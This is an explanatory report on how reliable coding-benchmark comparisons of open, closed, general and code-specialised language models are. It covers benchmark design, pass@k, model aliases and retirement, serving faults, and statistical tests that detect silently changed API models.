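# How reliable are comparisons of open, closed, general and code-specialised language models on software engineering tasks?

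## What a comparison of language models on coding tasks measures

To compare language models on coding tasks, evaluators give several models the same programming problems, run tests on the resulting code and report which model solved the most. Developers publish these comparisons when they launch a model, researchers publish them as papers, and companies run private ones before choosing a supplier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement from September 2026, compares two OpenAI models with three from Anthropic and one from Google on six coding benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). On one of these, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. Each score depends on the testing setup as well as the model, so differences in either could contribute to the 2.1-point gap.

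### Kinds of model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one. Its weights, the numbers set in training, determine those probabilities. The developer of a closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service or licensed resellers. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model, such as Qwen3 or Kimi K2, though its training data may still be secret. Many users of open-weight models instead rent them from a host, a company that serves them over the internet.

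In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input. They define a closed model as everything behind the interface, where a hidden procedure, possibly involving more than one language model, turns input text into output text. A results table that lists "Claude" or "GPT" beside "Qwen3" may therefore be comparing a whole system with a single set of weights.

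Models also differ in what they were trained for. General models learn from many kinds of text, including code. Code-specialised models get extra training on code or programming tasks, and their developers offer them mainly for that work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early one, Codex, made by further training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. The largest Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short problems, while GPT-3, its general relative, solved none. Even then, the difference between general and code-specialised models was a matter of degree. GPT-J, another general model, got about 8% of its training data from GitHub and solved 11.4% of the problems.

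### Kinds of benchmark

Older coding benchmarks test whether a model can write one short function. Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems in HumanEval by hand because GitHub, the source of their training data, already held solutions to many public problems. Each problem gives the function's name, its inputs and a plain-English description, such as "return the list with every element increased by one". Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then run the model's code on sample inputs. Earlier work had compared the code's text with a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues ran the code because many different programs can be correct. On a standard measure of text overlap, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, now considers many classic coding benchmarks saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the leading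 models.

Most current comparisons use larger tasks, which a model carries out as an agent by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. For *SWE-bench*, the best-known design, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, 438,000 lines on average, and has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The human fixes edit about 33 lines on average.

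Two groups of hidden tests grade the patch. Fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone, and pass-to-pass tests check that nothing else broke. Claude 2, the best model of 2023, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but it worked from files picked by a search program and could not run code. Claude Fable 5 reached 95% in June 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had checked. Only part of the gap between the two scores is due to the models, because the task sets differed and the set-ups were very different. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists the benchmark's many successors, including versions for other programming languages, for issues that include images, and for longer and harder changes (SWE-bench Pro).

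Terminal benchmarks also cover command-line jobs other than fixing code, such as configuring a system or training a small model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a task in Terminal-Bench consists of an instruction, a Docker container (an isolated, reproducible computing environment), a test suite and a reference solution. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, and version 4.0, which appears in OpenAI's table, has 66.

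### One request, from prompt to score

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a single run in detail. The prompt contains the issue, the repository, the available tools, a token budget and an instruction not to modify the tests. A scaffold, the software that turns the model into an agent, sends the prompt to the model and receives an action, such as a shell command. It executes the action in a container and returns the output with a reminder of the remaining budget. This repeats until the model submits its work or passes a limit of two million tokens of fresh input and output. Epoch AI cuts off the container's network access and deletes the repository's later history, which includes the human fix. The hidden tests run at the end.

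Each request in the loop goes through an API (the interface through which programs reach a model) and may pass through an aggregator, which forwards it to one of many hosts. The host's inference backend runs the weights, possibly in compressed form, with settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. A closed provider may add its own instructions, filter the answer or send the request to a different model. Epoch AI found that the scaffold is the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark, and the host is the most important choice in accessing an open-weight model.

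Even the list of tasks varies. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that its omissions changed the score of one model it checked by about a tenth of a point, so the task list is a small source of error. Other sources are large. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

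### Resolve rate and pass@k

For repository tasks the usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose hidden tests pass after the model's change. Short-function benchmarks more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

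pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt fails. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

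Chen and colleagues' formula is unbiased because it averages over every group of k attempts among the n. A simpler method takes the observed success rate of 0.30 and computes 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, but Chen and colleagues show that its estimates are too low on average.

A high pass@k can still mislead readers about what a developer would get in practice, because it assumes an oracle who already knows the tests and picks a passing attempt. A version of Codex with further training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt with the highest average token probability, which requires no tests, the model solved 44.5%. The best temperature can also depend on k. For one smaller Codex model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison that uses the same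 temperature for both favours one of the two measures.

A single study may use different numbers of attempts for closed and open-weight models. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the example of StarCoder, whose developers drew 200 attempts per problem from open models and 20 from models behind an API. Both estimates are unbiased, but on a problem that a model solves half the time, the standard error of pass@1 is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 attempts and 11 with 20. Running an agent costs far more than generating a short function, so repository and terminal studies use even fewer attempts, often between one and five per task.

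### Which claims a score can support

Michaelov and colleagues name three obstacles to drawing conclusions from closed models. The versioning problem is that a model's name may not keep referring to the same system, because providers update models, sometimes unannounced, and retire old ones, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. The credit assignment problem is that hidden instructions, filters, search tools and other components affect the output, so outsiders can't tell how much of a score is due to the language model. The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns little besides text, so researchers can't see how close the model came to producing the correct fix or inspect its internal states.

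How much damage this does depends on the claim. The table gives the verdicts of Michaelov and colleagues beside a coding example for each.

| Kind of claim | Coding example | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A system fixed this bug once | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluation | This model resolves 60% of these issues | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Sufficient |
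| Comparison | Model A resolves more issues than model B | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Sufficient |
| Interpretation from behaviour | A beats B because of its training on code | Only in principle, if all three are solved | Sufficient |
| Interpretation from internals | These parts of the network track variable types | Insufficient | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

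The right-hand column holds when researchers run known weights on their own machines, but it is too favourable for much coding research. Michaelov and colleagues say that rented open-weight models also solve the versioning problem, but Epoch AI measured different scores from different hosts for every open model it tried. The information restriction problem matters less for coding than for most subjects, because running a test suite requires only the patch. According to the checklist in Michaelov and colleagues' paper, text output is enough in principle to pick the best model on a given dataset.

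The main remaining objection to comparing closed models is credit assignment, and the verdict of "only in principle" seems right for a scientist but too strict for a buyer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives an unusually clear example, because the two products have identical weights. Fable, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards that hand certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos scored 88% and Fable 84.3%, and the older model took over partway through 20.9% of Fable's trials. The 84.3% is the relevant score for a company deciding whether to pay for Fable, because the handovers are part of the product. A scientist studying what the weights can do needs the 88%, and could not have worked it out with access to Fable alone. There is also no standard correction to apply, since on SWE-bench Pro Mythos scored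 80% and Fable 80.3%.

The choice can even reverse a ranking. The next versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again share one set of weights, but Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 of 55.8% for Fable 5.1, which is publicly available, and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Taken at face value, these scores place Astra above Fable 5.1 but below Mythos 5.1.

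Michaelov and colleagues accept comparisons of closed systems "as complete commercial products", provided the versions are fixed and nobody claims to know why one system did better. A buyer doesn't need to know why, but does need the version to stay fixed, though only for as long as the purchase matters. The buyer also has to check that the product tested is the one on sale. OpenAI notes that its scores are the best achieved at any effort setting, and that it ran its models in a research environment or through the API, where system prompts and tools can differ from those in ChatGPT.

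### Four kinds of validity

Weak statistics or badly chosen tasks can make a comparison unreliable even when access to the models is perfect. Methodologists group such threats by which of four kinds of validity they affect.

*Conclusion validity* means that the data show a real difference rather than luck. Astra's lead of 2.1 points over Fable 5.1 may be luck, because it is barely larger than the standard error of a single Claude score on that benchmark, which Anthropic puts at 1.6 to 2 points. *Internal validity* means that the models themselves caused the difference, which fails if one of them ran in a better scaffold. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%. *Construct validity* means that the score measures the intended ability. Anthropic reviewed failed runs on DeepSWE, another benchmark in OpenAI's table, and found sound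 solutions that failed because the hidden tests fitted only one reference solution.

A result has *external validity* if it carries over to other tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from a single project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five. *TerminalWorld* (2026) raises a similar doubt about terminal benchmarks, whose tasks often differ from developers' routine work. Scores can fall sharply on other tasks. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which used newer issues from a wider range of projects, a leading combination of agent and model resolved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, but no combination resolved more than 19.25% of the new set. Harder issues may explain part of the drop, but the best combination also did worse on projects outside the original SWE-bench than on those inside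 it (18.89% against 22.96%), even though the outside projects had smaller and generally simpler codebases.

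## Model names, snapshots and retirement in commercial APIs

To repeat a test of a closed model, an evaluator has to know exactly which model was tested, and the name in a results table often doesn't specify this. For example, a program can request OpenAI's GPT-4o as `gpt-4o`, an alias that OpenAI can point at newer weights, or as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, a snapshot with one fixed set of weights. OpenAI runs the weights within a serving system, which typically includes a router that sends each request to a machine, safety classifiers that screen the text, and sampling code that picks each token. The customer chooses only the model name, and a change in any of these components can change a benchmark score.

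### Aliases and fixed names

OpenAI released three snapshots of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when `gpt-4o` had started to point at the August snapshot. Another user posted their own list of aliases and recalled that the switch came about a month after the August release, but nobody produced an official log. The alias still pointed at the August snapshot long after the November one came out. A paper that used `gpt-4o` around September 2024 and gives no exact dates could therefore be reporting results from either the May or the August snapshot. Most aliases on the list have only one possible target, so the problem affects only a few names, but GPT-4o was a very popular one.

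Of the three large American developers, Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep models fixed. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and gives any new version its own identifier. But the identifiers are easy to misread. Older ones end in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and have a shorter alias, `claude-sonnet-4-5`, for the most recent snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. Identifiers from version 4.6 onwards have no date, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it has the same form as the alias `claude-sonnet-4-5`. The difference matters little for Sonnet 4.5, which had only one snapshot. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had two, from June and October 2024, so a paper that gives only the product name could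 be referring to either.

Google makes a weaker promise, telling customers that stable models "usually don't change". It moves its "latest" aliases with every new release, sometimes to a preview or experimental model. According to its release notes, `gemini-flash-latest` moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Under Google's rule, the alias should have moved again with the Flash releases of July, August and September, but Google didn't record a move in the entries for those releases. Results collected under this name between late January and early September could therefore come from as many as five models.

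Google also redirects names that look fixed. On 8 October 2026 it began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash`, a stable model it had released eight weeks earlier, to `gemini-3.8-flash`. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that copies Google's announcements, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have also gone to `gemini-3.8-flash`, a model from a different product line, since 1 December 2026. Some old scripts will fail because the newer model rejects settings that the older one accepted. Others may keep running and record the new model's answers under the old model's name. An error message is much safer for research, and Anthropic's service returns one when a script requests a retired model.

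The table compares the three developers' written terms as of late 2026. OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model, but its deprecation policy contains no promise about weights or serving software.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed name | Dated identifier, where one exists | Dated up to version 4.5, undated from 4.6 | Stable name, which "usually" doesn't change |
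| Alias | Undated name listed beside a dated one | Older models only | "Latest" names, which move with every release |
| Minimum notice of retirement | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | 2 weeks for previews; no minimum for stable models in the model guide |
| Request to a retired name | Fails | Fails | Fails, or goes to a newer model |

### The version of the API

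An API has its own versions, which determine what a request may contain. Programs that use Anthropic's service specify the API version in a header, a labelled line sent with each request, and specify the model separately. Anthropic's *API versions* lists three versions since 2023. The newest, from October 2026, removes temperature and two other sampling settings, and requests that include any of them fail, regardless of the model.

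Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a temperature setting under the previous API version. An evaluator who moves an old test of that model to the new version has to delete the setting, which may change how outputs are sampled. The score could then change even though the weights and model identifier are the same. This is easy to miss because Anthropic's client library fills in the version header automatically.

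### Changes behind a fixed identifier

Anthropic warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling code can change while an identifier and its weights stay the same, and describes the resulting differences as minor. They were not minor in August and September 2025, when three faults in its serving system overlapped. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's account of them:

- The router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this happened to 16% of requests.
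- Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, disrupted the step that finds the most probable next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

These figures give only an upper limit on the damage to a benchmark score. If 16% of benchmark runs went to the wrong servers and every one of them failed, a true score of 60% would drop to about 50%. In early August, when the router misdirected 0.8% of requests, the score could lose at most half a point. This calculation assumes that the misdirected requests were concentrated in a few runs, which is plausible because a conversation that had once gone to the wrong server tended to stay there. If each request had been misdirected independently, a rate of 16% would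 have affected nearly every run of an agent that makes dozens of requests.

The risk also depended on where a team bought access. By Anthropic's count, the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's, so two teams testing the same snapshot on the same day could have had very different exposure to it. Anthropic opened a public incident, which its *Model output quality* (2025) records as closed on 17 September. Anyone who recorded when they ran Claude that summer can compare those dates with the company's account.

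Developers also change serving systems on purpose. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 announce that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. On Sonnet 4.6 the pattern may be missing when a request changes the temperature, which suggests that Anthropic inserts it by adjusting how the sampling code picks tokens. The notes don't include a measurement of the watermark's effect on code, which may be negligible. Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers statistically.

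### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known claim that a closed model had got worse at coding comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and submitted each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's answers and 10% of the June version's. The researchers called the accepted answers "directly executable". Many readers concluded that OpenAI had damaged the model.

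The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that the June version had started to wrap its code in the formatting marks that chat programs use to display code, and that the judge could not run answers containing them. They argued that this was a change in the model's behaviour but not evidence of lost capability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later removed the extra text and graded the answers again. The March version stayed at 52% and the June version rose to 70%. With only 50 problems, an 18-point gain is slightly less than two standard errors, so the new grades are weak evidence of improvement and no evidence of decline.

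The study compared two snapshots, `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`, and its results show the risk of using an alias. OpenAI moved the plain name `gpt-4` from the March snapshot to the June one, which could have broken a program that ran the model's answers directly. A benchmark with an equally strict grader could likewise have ranked GPT-4 below a rival, even though its code was no worse. Because the study compared two different snapshots, it can't show that a fixed snapshot changes over time.

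Nobody can rerun the experiment through OpenAI's standard API. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June snapshot's shutdown for 23 October 2026.

### Retirement

Once a developer shuts down a snapshot, outsiders can't produce new answers with it. They can regrade old patches if the original team saved them, but they can't find out whether a score was luck or whether a better scaffold would have raised it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 2 as retired on 21 July 2025, so outsiders can no longer test it in a modern scaffold to see how much of its gap to current models on SWE-bench is due to its old set-up. Epoch AI's comparison of scaffolds on GPT-5 will also be impossible to repeat once OpenAI shuts the model down on 11 December 2026.

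The table gives lifetimes for selected models, counted from the release date or the date in the identifier. The release dates of the two older Gemini models come from *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese edition of Google's shutdown list.

| Model | Released or dated | Shut down or redirected | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
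| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 December 2026 (redirected) | 17 |
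| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 8 October 2026 (redirected) | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (redirected) | 2 |

Commercial models now have shorter lifetimes. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models last roughly 12 to 17 months, so if peer review takes a year, a paper may appear just before the models it tested are retired. Google can retire its newest models before researchers have written a paper about them.

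Anthropic's dates are the easiest to plan around because the company lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, which for the newest ones is a year after release. In early 2026 it gave 5 August as the earliest date for Claude Opus 4.1 and 29 September for Sonnet 4.5. It retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Sonnet 4.5 two months after its listed date. On this record, researchers can count on a year of access but not much more. They should be able to check the Claude Fable 5.1 scores in OpenAI's launch table until at least 1 September 2027.

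OpenAI's minimum of six months' notice is longer than Anthropic's 60 days, but OpenAI has not always kept to it. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. The policy allows faster retirement when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI lists no reason in this case.

OpenAI promises only three months' notice before retiring specialised variants, including its Codex models for coding, so it can retire a code-specialised model before the general model it was compared with. In July 2026 it shut down five Codex models, including GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex. GPT-5 remained available until December, and GPT-5.1 is due to remain available until April 2027. Since July, nobody has been able to use OpenAI's standard service to check a published comparison between either model and its Codex variant.

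Other companies that sell the same model set their own retirement dates. GitHub (2026) planned to drop Claude Opus 4.6 from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September 2026, while Anthropic plans to serve that model until at least February 2027. GitHub kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans and withdrew it from everyone else. Dates can also differ between one company's own platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer on Google's developer forum noticed that the model had no shutdown date on the Gemini API but a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on Google's cloud platform.

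A retired model may become available again. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying, has committed to preserving the weights, and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Independent researchers still can't depend on either arrangement to check an old result today.

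### What the names in a results table identify

SvelteBench tests whether models can write working components for Svelte 5, a framework for building websites. According to Svelte Themes' *Svelte Bench*, the software prompts the models and runs automated tests on the components they return. The project's results table of December 2026 lists dated snapshots alongside "latest" aliases, anonymous test models and a quantised model (stored with fewer bits per weight) that was run locally. The rows differ in how precisely they identify what was tested, although readers naturally treat each row as one model.

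| Kind of entry | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | One set of weights | The state of the serving system on the day of the test |
| "Latest" alias | A product line | The weights, unless the table gives the date of the run and the developer logs each move of the alias |
| Anonymous test model | A system that was reachable under a code name for a while | The developer, the weights and whether the model ever went on sale in that form |
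| Locally quantised model | The original open weights, if the entry names the exact release | The compression method and the inference backend, unless the entry gives them |

A score for an anonymous model shows little more than that some system once solved these tasks. The quantised model, listed alongside commercial services, may be the only entry in the table that someone else could still rerun in five years, provided that the exact file and backend are recorded. However, its score is for the compressed version, and the full-size model might do better.

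Tidier tables also leave out details about what was tested. The Kotlin Benchmark, which tests agents on tasks in the programming language Kotlin, listed "Claude Code + Opus 5.5 high" in first place in November 2026, with 75.3% of tasks solved. The entry names the agent, the model and the effort setting, but gives no model identifier. Anthropic lists only one identifier for Opus 5.5, so a reader can work out which weights were used. The version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is harder to recover, and it can matter a great deal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the agent in March and April 2026 led to six weeks of complaints about quality, although the API and the weights were unaffected. The fifth-place agent, Junie, uses both Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Luna, so its 69.7% is not a score for either model alone.

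## Tests that detect a changed or substituted model

An evaluator who suspects that an endpoint has changed can test it from the outside by comparing samples of text from two sources. These may be one endpoint on two dates, or a host's endpoint and a trusted copy of the model it advertises. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that the sources' output distributions, P and Q, are equal, meaning that both sources give the same answers with the same probabilities. The evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. A good test has a low false-alarm rate (it seldom rejects when nothing has changed) and high power (it usually rejects when something has).

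Rerunning a few prompts by hand is not enough to show that a model has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave several Claude models 25 programming prompts through Anthropic's web interface. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the failure just as well.

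### Log-probability tracking

The cheapest test uses more than the text of an answer. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process each request in a batch with other customers' requests and on different chips, and both affect rounding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages:

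1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token of output and record the log probabilities.
2. Repeat this N times for each endpoint or date.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a response lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log probability in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each sample.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic S.
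6. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N and compute S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

In symbols, with n tokens and averages ā⁽¹⁾ and ā⁽²⁾:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

In an invented example, an evaluator sends three requests on Monday and three on Friday, and only two tokens, A and B, appear.

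| Request | Monday, A | Monday, B | Friday, A | Friday, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Second | −0.52 | −1.25 | −0.62 | −1.05 |
| Third | −0.48 | −1.15 | −0.58 | −0.95 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so S is 0.15. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three. Swapping Monday's third response with Friday's first, for example, gives an S of 0.06. Only two splits reach 0.15, the real one and its mirror image, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three requests a day, so the test can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the two days' values don't overlap. Four requests a day allow 70 splits and a p-value as low as 0.029.

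To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all. They gave some a little extra training, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. The table compares three methods at 10 samples per prompt. AUC is the chance that comparing an altered model with its original gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

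| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Smallest share of deleted weights it detects well | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1/2 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so it is uncertain which has the higher overall AUC, but their costs clearly differ by more than a thousandfold. The main drawback is that few endpoints return log probabilities. Of the 813 endpoints listed by OpenRouter, an aggregator, 710 answered a test request and 164 of those (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access further. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models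 on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at 10 hosts, for more than four months in total. They compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24 and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked four of the hosts about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

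Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the tracked endpoints served open-weight models, so these counts alone don't show a large difference between open and closed models. The paper doesn't say how many endpoints served each kind, but only three of the hosts, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, sell closed models, so grouping endpoints by host approximately separates the two. An endpoint-year is one endpoint tracked for a year.

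| | OpenAI, xAI and Azure | The other seven hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 37 | 152 |
| Endpoint-years | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Suspected changes | 3 | 34 |
| Changes per endpoint-year | 0.27 | 1.08 |

If changes had been equally common everywhere, about 27 of the 37 would have occurred at the seven hosts of open-weight models. In fact 34 did, so their rate was still about four times that of the other three hosts. The hosts probably caused these changes, since published weights don't change by themselves. Azure had two changes in 1.6 endpoint-years, a higher rate than at several hosts of open-weight models. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, including on `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which was tracked between June and December 2025. This is good evidence that some dated snapshots are stable in practice. It doesn't cover Claude or Gemini, because neither Anthropic nor Google was among the 10 hosts.

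### Tests that need only text

Most endpoints return only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed the best-known test for this case, and the later methods build on their framing of the problem. The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the sources is then:

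average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

If two answers from the same source agree at 60 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at 50, the distance is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. If the sources are the same, the expected distance is zero. Again, shuffling the answers between the two samples shows how large a distance chance can produce.

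With 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and 11 endpoints matched neither. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hosts Fireworks and Groq passed on Wikipedia text but failed on HumanEval's programming problems, so a test on ordinary prose may miss a change that affects code.

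*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs fewer tokens than comparing whole answers. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero a model normally picks the most likely token every time, but near a tie, tiny rounding differences make it alternate between the two. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time.

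To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The evaluator then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later checks need only three answers to each. A single border input would be unreliable, because a model evenly split between two tokens gives the same token all three times with a probability of 1/4. This would happen on all five inputs in only about one check in a thousand.

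The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered models like those in the earlier benchmark, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Outside records rarely confirm such detections, but Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the study provides little evidence about the expensive models at the top of coding leaderboards. The method also fails when a host hides the model's reasoning, because the evaluator can't see the first token.

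### Checking outputs against a trusted run

An evaluator who has the weights can check individual answers instead of comparing distributions. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator feeds a host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares each token with the one that copy would have picked. The mismatch score is zero if the two tokens match. Otherwise it is the gap between the trusted copy's scores for the two tokens, up to a fixed limit. Checking the whole answer takes one pass through the model, so it needs much less computation than generating the answer.

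Sampling normally involves random numbers, so the evaluator and the host need to share a seed. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens match when the host runs the model correctly, and Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Few hosts offer suitable seeds, but no seed is needed at temperature zero. However, a dishonest host could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

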